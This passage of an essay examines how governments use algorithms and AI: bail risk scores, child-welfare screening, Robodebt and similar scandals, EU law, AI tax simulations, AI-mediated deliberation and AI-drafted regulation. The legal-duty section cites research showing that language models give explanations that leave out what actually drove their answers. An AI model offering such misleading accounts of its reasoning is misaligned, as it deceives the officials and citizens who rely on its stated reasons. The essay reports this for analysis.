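The better judges overrode the model about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts outside the model. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants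 in unrelated cases.

Public scrutiny of judges did not help much. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed detention recommendations much more closely just before the vote and returned to their earlier behavior afterward, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

These judges, rather than a machine, clearly still controlled bail decisions. But most of them used that control badly, at least by the standard the law set for them, which is awkward for defenders of human judgement.

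### Child-welfare screening

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a risk model has helped them, which Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes as the first of its kind in child welfare. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the model uses county records to estimate how likely a court is to remove a child from home within two years, and turns this into a score from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, staff see a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to.

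For more than a year after the launch, a fault fed incorrect data into some of the calculations, which allowed researchers to see what staff do when the score is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Staff investigated only 66 per cent of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that it marked by mistake. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of families whose true score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others.

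Staff were probably right to look again. After visiting the homes, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. The investigators don't see the score, so they were not just repeating it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff did so well because they could still look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. It is uncertain whether people who start work with the score in front of them would notice the same mistakes. This matters for the takeover claim because the power to overrule a score is worth little if staff can no longer tell when the score is wrong.

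The evidence on race is more complicated. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the county would have made if it had used only the score to decide which cases to investigate.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
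| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the county never intended to use the score alone. They compared staff decisions before and after the launch, over a longer period, and found that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white families by 3.3 points, from about 11. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution. The results are compatible, because the model alone would have treated Black and white families more differently than staff did, while staff who had the model treated them a little more alike than before.

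Whether an algorithm appears more accurate than people can depend on which version of the data researchers use. Stapleton and colleagues originally reported that the score alone would have been more accurate than staff, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent. After the county sent them corrected data, they found that staff were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent.

The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial in a different American county, reported in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial covered 4,681 reports of suspected child maltreatment. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for some families but not others, and were free to disregard it. They looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated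 no more families overall.

The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them time searching through a family's history and let them think more about what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. That estimate is less certain than the trial's results, because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided. Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

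These workers added something when most of the bail judges didn't, probably in part because they had a fresh account of what had happened to the child, access to the files, and colleagues to argue with. The judges had a report and a few minutes. The studies use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the conditions of the job matter more than whether a human is formally in charge.

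### Overseeing a biased system

Officials may also fail to correct an unfair system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 recruitment or banking professionals in Italy and Germany, in an experiment described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then looked at twelve pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if they chose well.

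Some participants worked alone, some received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others received advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model from causing discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Italians and Germans tended to prefer people of their own nationality, and the professionals could override the fair model to suit such preferences.

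The experiment had small stakes, and following the biased model may have produced better results, since in the researchers' own tests it predicted performance in the hiring task with 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for the fair one. That makes the setting more realistic in one respect, because interviewed participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight isn't enough, and recommends continuous checks on the results and clearer rules on when to override the AI.

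### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal

In the worst failures, officials either had no part in the individual decisions or contributed to the mistake. The cases below are often cited as warnings about AI, though two of them involved no machine learning.

| System | Method | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Averaging of annual income | About 433,000 |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Fixed rules for comparing records | About 40,000 |
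| Dutch childcare benefits, until 2019 | Strict rules, investigations by officials and, from 2013, a learning risk model | Tens of thousands of parents |

**Robodebt** compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first six months, lost their job, and correctly reported no income for thirteen fortnights on benefits. Averaging would attribute A$1,000 to them in every fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden A$13,000. The agency asked people in this position to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before, and raised a debt if they couldn't.

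Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. At its peak, the automated scheme handled about that many in a week. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging had no proper legal basis. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, when it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. It later agreed to repay about A$751 million and cancel the remaining debts, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report, after hearing from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

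**MiDAS** was Michigan's system for unemployment benefits. It compared claimants' records with their employers' and spread earnings over periods in which people hadn't earned them. When it found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If no satisfactory answer came within about ten days, it could record a finding of fraud without an official reviewing the case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

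The agency ended these automatic findings in 2015. When it reviewed some 22,000 of them, it found that about 93 per cent were wrong. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

The Dutch case is the hardest to blame on software. The tax authority accused parents of childcare benefits fraud and often demanded back a whole year's money because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Courts upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk model the authority also used. The model learned from past cases which applications looked suspicious, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications but were not told why the model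 had picked them.

A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority for using nationality in a discriminatory way. The state has since been paying compensation, but this cannot restore the homes, jobs or marriages that many families lost.

The simplest method in the table harmed the most people. In both Robodebt and MiDAS, the agency had shifted the burden of proof to the claimant and removed the official who might have noticed that the calculations made no sense. A more advanced model could have made fewer mistakes, but the agency would still have turned a mistaken flag into a debt.

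### Amsterdam's abandoned pilot

Amsterdam tried much harder to avoid such an outcome. Officials wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city chose a type of model that people could inspect, left out gender and nationality, hired outside experts and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who opposed the plan.

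The first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and the difference shrank. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city dropped the model, which also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being better at finding problems.

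Critics can reasonably conclude from Amsterdam's pilot that a fair model is very hard to build, even for a careful city with money to spend. But the pilot is also evidence that handing these decisions to AI is not inevitable, because the city tested the system before relying on it, kept its caseworkers, and could easily go back to the old process.

### Legal limits in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for welfare, since a parliament can use it to permit automated decisions.

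The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR also seemed to exempt companies that produce a score but leave the decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a woman who was then refused a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information. It argued that Article 22 did not apply to its scoring because the bank had made the decision. The bank had never seen the calculation, so it could hardly explain it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

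Override rates therefore have legal as well as scientific interest. If an agency's staff accept 99 scores in 100, it will struggle to argue that they, rather than the score, decide. If they reject a third of the strongest flags, as Allegheny's staff did, the argument is much better. (American agencies aren't subject to the GDPR, and European police and criminal courts follow separate data rules.)

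The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in welfare, hiring, credit and the courts. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. GDPR rights apply in the meantime.

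### The argument over human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, thinks that requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the clerk who approved the decision, even if the clerk had no realistic chance of spotting the error. Green proposes that agencies show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification.

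The European experiment and the bail judges' record support Green's doubts, but the child-welfare studies show that oversight can work. Keeping algorithms out can also do harm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on several years of New York City bail cases and simulated its decisions. They estimated that it could cut crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Even a fraction of that reduction would keep many people who have not been convicted out of jail.

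These figures assume that the court follows the model's recommendations, and Kentucky shows how much real results can differ from a simulation. Kleinberg's findings are a good reason to try such tools, but Green's argument supports requiring a trial like Grimon and Mills's first. That requirement might well have allowed their county to go ahead, but it should have stopped Robodebt, whose legal and arithmetical faults could be found without an experiment.

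### Who could change or stop these systems

Legislators and agencies set the objective in all these cases. Kentucky's legislature chose which labels would lead to a recommendation, and the Dutch tax authority chose to count nationality. When a learning model found patterns its owners hadn't asked for, as in Amsterdam, the owners could still decide what to do about them.

The power to override a single decision varied much more. Bail judges and hotline staff had it and used it often. MiDAS could find fraud without an official reviewing the case, so the first person able to object was the claimant, who might not know about the finding. For the claimant, the system came close to the bottom row of the scale of authority, with no practical way to reverse the decision.

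Governments could withdraw the systems, and several did. Oregon also dropped a child-welfare screening tool in 2022 over concerns about racial bias. But withdrawal can be slow. Robodebt continued for more than four years after officials first received legal warnings. The people with the strongest reasons to end it had the least power to do so, and needed help from legal aid lawyers, journalists and courts.

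Agencies delegated decisions about other people to scoring systems. Those people had no say and often didn't know that a score existed. This counts against the claim that the public is giving its decisions away, as does the fact that the power to make these decisions belonged to the state. An agency could still lose some of that power if its newer staff never learn to judge cases without the score. It can check for this by having them assess some cases with the score hidden.

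## AI systems that design, draft or recommend public policy

Some AI tools help to make rules, whereas a risk score applies a rule to one person at a time. A single mistake in making a rule can affect everyone it covers. The least powerful of these rule-making tools search for good policies in a simulated economy. Others summarise public opinion or draft laws, and one has the title of minister.

### Tax policy in a simulated economy

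*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a project led by the software company Salesforce that used trial and error to look for a good income tax. In its simulation, four or ten workers on a small grid gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers earn more per house than others. Each worker is a neural network that learns to balance its after-tax income against the effort of earning it. Another network, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the program shares out the revenue equally. Over many runs, the workers adapt to the taxes and the planner adapts to the workers.

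The researchers chose the planner's objective. In one version it was

social welfare = equality × productivity,

where equality is 1 if everyone has the same and 0 if one worker has everything, and productivity is total income. Suppose one set of tax rates yields 1,000 coins and an equality of 0.50, and another yields 850 coins and 0.65. They score 500 and 552.5, so the planner prefers the second, although it makes the economy 15 per cent smaller. If the researchers had squared productivity before multiplying, the first would win. No amount of simulation can show which formula is right.

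Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision, the two produced nearly the same taxes. In the simulated world with four workers, the planner scored about 12 per cent higher on equality multiplied by productivity, and with ten workers 8.6 per cent higher. Saez's formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. In the simulation, however, the best builder bought less wood and stone when its income was taxed more, so the poorer workers who sold those materials earned less.

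The formula also shows how much depends on the behaviour that a model assumes. It sets the tax rate at a given income to

(1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*).

In the tax formula, *G* is how much society values an extra coin for people above a given income, *a* describes how incomes are distributed around that level, and *e* is how strongly incomes respond to tax. For example, with invented values of 0.2 for *G* and 1.5 for *a*, the formula gives a tax rate of 38 per cent when *e* is 0.87 and 15 per cent when *e* is 3. Zheng and colleagues estimated *e* at about 0.87 from the simulation's data using the usual method, but the formula produced the best results when they set *e* to about 3.

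Real people can also emigrate, hide income or vote the government out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not responding in ways the model leaves out. In the simulations in the project's first paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), the AI's tax improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16 per cent. In a test on people hired online, it did about as well as Saez's formula on that measure, and better on one that gives more weight to the poor.

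Zheng and colleagues said their results were not ready for real-world use, and the project is now mainly of historical interest. Its successors replace the simple workers with language models. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both the planner and 100 workers, whose jobs and opinions are based partly on American census data. The planner's tax raised simulated welfare by 93 per cent compared with actual US rates. This gain is less impressive than it looks because the welfare measure included a large penalty whenever the model rated workers as dissatisfied with their taxes. When the researchers let three simulated workers elect the planner, two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

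Better models may behave more like people, but *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) concludes that simulations using language models can't yet replace experiments on humans. Governments also have no simple way to check a forecast, since nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies they rejected. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) add that a rough estimate can enter the official record and become the baseline for later models. They also worry that a simulation can turn an argument about what a society owes its members into a technical question for the modelling team. Still, they expect governments to adopt these tools slowly, partly because politicians fear being blamed if a simulation they relied on proves wrong.

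### Letting people vote on the rule

Researchers can avoid choosing a formula for welfare by asking people which policy they prefer. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this at the AI company DeepMind with a four-player game. Each round, the players decide how many of their coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among them.

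Suppose a rich player puts in five of ten coins, and three poor players each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows what three standard rules would pay in this example, and how the AI's rule did in votes against each across all the games.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets | Votes for the AI's rule instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
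| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The researchers first trained neural networks to play and vote like the people in earlier games. They then used reinforcement learning to search for a rule that would win the networks' votes, and tested it on new people. Each person played ten rounds under each of two rules, voted for one, and then played for more money under one of them. Each rule's chance of being chosen matched its share of the group's votes.

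The winning rule resembles the third rule in the table but pays almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal games it got 47.4 per cent of the vote against the third rule, which is too close to tell which one players preferred. But it got 63.3 per cent against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

When the researchers replaced the simulated players that imitated people with perfectly self-interested ones, the AI found a rule that favoured the three poor players and neglected the rich one. Under this rule, real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. 57.2 per cent of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour.

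People had more say in Koster and colleagues' study than in the AI Economist, but the researchers still decided that the most popular rule should win. They acknowledge that this could let a majority exploit a minority. They also reject "AI government", in which software makes policy without human intervention, and see their method as a way to develop proposals for elected representatives.

### Summarising what people think

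AI can also help people to write a shared position in their own words. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system they call the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
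2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the program uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The people rank the best drafts themselves and criticise the winner.
5. The system revises the statement, and the people vote again.

In the main test, 75 groups compared the AI's statements with those of a human mediator, who could earn a generous bonus for writing the one the group preferred. The groups chose the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. Groups also disagreed less after using the system, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions.

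Less disagreement isn't always an improvement, since a group may come to agree because its members learned something or because some of them gave in. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by the critic Volpe, who argues that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus.

The people in these small groups could see when a statement misrepresented them and vote against it. This check weakens as groups grow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that it is already hard to evaluate a summary of 1,000 opinions, for example to check whether the AI invented some of them. They suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further steps. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But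 if 100 residents oppose a plan and sit one to a table, their objection could disappear in the first step, even though together they would fill ten tables.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read, write and return to the discussion. That would save effort, but it would also remove the people who notice when a statement is wrong.

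The British government already uses a simpler AI tool, Consult, to find the main themes in responses to public consultations and label each response with the themes it mentions. *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Horton, 2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. The review informed the government's decision to abolish the water regulator, Ofwat. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If that was the total, they had about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read most of them closely.

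The official tests are encouraging. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses on benefit reform, and Consult's labels matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' labels matched one another's. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes an earlier Scottish test in which reviewers left the labels unchanged for 60 per cent of responses, and the differences hardly affected which themes ranked highest. However, automation bias may affect people who see the AI's answer first. To address this, the UK's Department for Transport also compared a similar tool's labels with those of people who had not seen them.

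Because a consultation isn't a vote, the ranking of themes may not be what matters most. One engineer who notices that a proposed safety valve will freeze in winter can be more useful than a thousand people who dislike the cost. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every automated summary affects what an institution learns, and that officials should be able to trace a summary back to what people wrote. Consult's users can still open the original responses, but they won't do so without a reason.

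### Announcements and legal powers

Several governments have announced that AI will write laws or make official decisions, but so far they have given the software far less legal power than the announcements implied.

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would link the country's laws to court rulings and data on public services, and use AI to suggest amendments. The Financial Times reported that the government expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70 per cent. In June, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. As an adviser, the system can't enact laws, and federal laws still need the approval of the country's rulers. The part-elected national council also has only an advisory role, so the public already had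 little power to block a law, and faster drafting gives it less time to object.

In July 2025, the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, had built a tool that it wanted to use to examine about 200,000 US federal regulations and help eliminate half of them by January 2026. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there said it had misread the law in several places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan. By November 2025, DOGE no longer existed as a central body, and the January deadline passed without cuts close to the planned scale.

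The use of AI to draft new rules may last longer. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used it for an unpublished aviation rule. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. "We want good enough," the department's chief lawyer said, according to notes of a meeting. The department hoped to turn an idea into a draft ready for White House review in thirty days.

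Gemini still cannot make law, because an official must adopt each rule. The agency must usually publish a draft, consider the public's comments and explain its decision, and repealing a rule generally requires the same steps. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's repeal of a car-safety rule because the agency had not properly explained why it dropped airbags. But in April 2025 Trump told agencies to skip the comment step when repealing rules they considered unlawful, where a legal exception allowed it. If officials rely on AI to decide which rules are unlawful and then skip the comments, they shut out the people most likely to notice its mistakes.

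Albania's virtual minister, Diella, began as a chatbot on the government's website. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the national information agency developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister that would make public tenders "100 per cent" free of corruption, and said it would take over decisions on tenders step by step. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so Diella's title did not give it a minister's legal authority.

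In December 2025, the head of the agency that built Diella was placed under house arrest, along with her deputy, in an investigation into suspected tender-rigging. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, Sula (2026), a critic of the project, called Diella a smokescreen for a plan to divert public money. The investigation shows why software alone can't make tenders incorruptible. People still decide what the state should buy, write the conditions and choose who builds the software. Rama continues to promote Diella. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

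Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. The law in all three countries puts a person in charge, but whether that person is in charge in practice depends on whether they read the draft, understand it and have time to reject it.

### The threat of algocracy

*The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), by the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher, examines government by algorithm, or "algocracy". Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can take part in the process and understand the reasons. Algorithms can prevent this by using data that people don't know about, or by reaching conclusions in ways that people can't follow. He sees this as a problem even if the decisions are good, because a government owes its citizens more than good results. He considers remedies such as human review and technology that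 helps people keep up, but doubts that they will be enough.

His argument works better against some of these tools than others. People can read a law even if AI drafted it, but a welfare claimant often can't see how a risk model works. The AI Economist's tax is a list of rates, so voters could calculate their bills and campaign against it. But the system often put the highest rates on middle incomes, and Zheng and colleagues said they could not give an intuitive explanation for its schedules. If a nurse asked why her rate was higher than a surgeon's, a finance minister who proposed such a tax could only answer that it had scored well in a simulation.

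Researchers can sometimes replace an AI's policy with one they understand. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained an AI to share out a common resource, studied what it did, and wrote a simpler rule they could explain. The simpler rule worked about as well, and players preferred it.

### The reply from administrative law

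Lawyers reply to Danaher that legislatures already give power to experts they don't fully understand, such as the chemists and engineers who set pollution limits, and that administrative law keeps those experts accountable. The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies could use machine learning within the existing rules if officials did so responsibly. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies the same body of law to AI systems that help govern AI. The comparison is a good one because agencies, like AI systems, know more than the politicians and judges who supervise them and may drift from their assigned purpose.

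American law limits how Congress delegates policymaking to agencies and how agencies use that power. Congress must give an agency a clear enough purpose, which the courts call an "intelligible principle", and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency has to consider the evidence and give its true reasons, and can't make up a better justification later. Affected people can comment before it acts. Judges may not know whether a pollution limit is correct, but they can check whether the agency ignored evidence or failed to explain itself. Caputo suggests similar rules for AI, and would leave some decisions, such as those on autonomous weapons, largely to humans.

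Limits on scope carry over best to newer AI. A legislature can forbid an agency from letting AI set criminal penalties, for example, without understanding how the AI works. Officials had to express the goals of 2017's algorithms in mathematical terms, so Coglianese and Lehr reasonably thought that algorithms would make it easier to state a clear purpose. But a chatbot asked to find unnecessary regulations will produce a list even if no one has decided what "unnecessary" means.

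The duty to give reasons is harder to transfer because a language model can fluently justify almost any rule, and its justification may have little to do with how it chose the rule. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's workings will eventually let us learn more about its reasons than we can about a human official's. If so, the duty could work better for AI than it does for agencies. Until then, the official who signs the rule should be able to defend it without relying on the model's account.

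### When the reviewers also use AI

Administrative law relies on different people checking the same rule, and this protection weakens if they all use the same software. Suppose a drafting model leaves a legal flaw in 10 per cent of rules. If a human reviewer misses one in ten of those flaws, 1 per cent of rules are issued with a flaw. If the reviewer instead uses the same model to check the drafts, and it misses eight in ten of those flaws, 8 per cent are. The agency has followed the procedure in both cases, and its records look the same.

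Important public comments can also be lost when AI processes them. A company can use AI to send an agency thousands of differently worded letters, the agency can use AI to summarise them, and a court can use AI to check whether the agency answered the main points. An engineer's warning about a valve, for example, could be left out of any of several summaries before anyone with the power to change the rule reads it.

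Reviewers could avoid this without giving up AI. They could use a different company's model, though models trained on similar data may share some errors. They could also read a random sample of drafts and comments before seeing the AI's analysis of them, as in the Department for Transport's blind test. Luo and colleagues propose that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and that the public record should name the person responsible for each important choice. These requirements would also suit AI-drafted rules.

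These checks need people who know the subject and have time to read. They are hard to fit into a thirty-day target for a new regulation, because careful review could easily take longer than the drafting.

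## Whether people hand over decisions willingly

An official who approves an AI's draft without reading it may lack the time, or may trust the software. Many supporters of the takeover claim think trust is the greater danger, because people who like the results will keep handing over more. Hochman (2026) illustrates this in *AI may not take over the world* with Solomon, an imaginary AI that has no wishes of its own. Solomon eases traffic jams and cuts smoking, so its users then ask how to end road deaths and terrorism. It recommends a ban on driving and the collection of private messages, and they click "Accept" each time.

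In this story, though, officials at Tel Aviv's city hall and the Health Ministry ask the first questions. The drivers and smokers never click anything, and the officials who do may not know what they are giving up. "Willingly" can describe several quite different situations, so a study of one may tell us little about the others.

### Four meanings of "willingly"

| Meaning | Example | A way to test for it |
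|---|---|---|
| An informed choice | A driver who knows how often a navigation app goes wrong decides to follow it | See whether people choose differently when they learn more |
| A habit | A student opens a chatbot before reading the question | See whether people use it less when they can set limits in advance |
| A choice made because everyone else has made it | A parent pays for a chatbot because the other pupils have one | Ask whether people would prefer that nobody used it |
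| A decision by an institution for others | A council scores benefit claims with software | Find out whether the people affected had a say |

Only the driver has clearly consented. The student may have made an informed choice in September and stopped making one by November. The parent would rather pay than be the only one who doesn't, but may still wish the product had never existed. The people claiming benefits haven't handed over any decisions, and neither have the defendants and claimants whom courts and welfare agencies score today.

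### Why people reject good algorithms and follow others

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people often decline to hand decisions to software, even when it is better at the job and money depends on the result. In most of their experiments, a statistical model and a person each forecast how well business students would do, and participants chose which forecasts their own pay would depend on. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*.

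People seem to hold algorithms to a higher standard than other people. According to *Human aversion?* (2025), they forgive a human for the same mistake that puts them off an algorithm. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that this is because people expect too much accuracy from algorithms at the start and doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes.

In 2018 the same three researchers found a simple remedy. They asked people to predict students' test scores and offered them the help of an imperfect model. People were much more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. They wanted some control over the result. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) cites research in which people became less averse to using an algorithm when they could influence its process or output, but not when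 they could only change its inputs.

Acceptance may not be a reliable sign of consent. If a company added a slider that let people move the software's answer by 2 per cent, many more of them might accept a decision that the software had almost entirely made.

Other experiments found the opposite. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The researchers called this *algorithm appreciation*. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

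The two sets of results are fairly consistent, given the differences in what participants had seen and how much control they kept. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, they could use as much of its advice as they liked, and the alternative was usually advice from strangers. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes and had to accept or reject its forecasts as a whole. The task also matters. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites 2019 work by Noah Castelo and colleagues, who found more aversion to algorithms in subjective tasks that seem to need human insight.

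Despite that last finding, many people ask chatbots what to text a partner. They may overcome their aversion because they can edit the message before sending it and because mistakes are hard to see. A student's actual grade shows whether a forecast of it was wrong, but a partner's cold reply could be due to the message or to a bad day.

Some people will pay to make a decision themselves. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate and when rejecting it costs them money. People also give up money to avoid relying on another person. In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let people bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings to keep control of the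 outcome.

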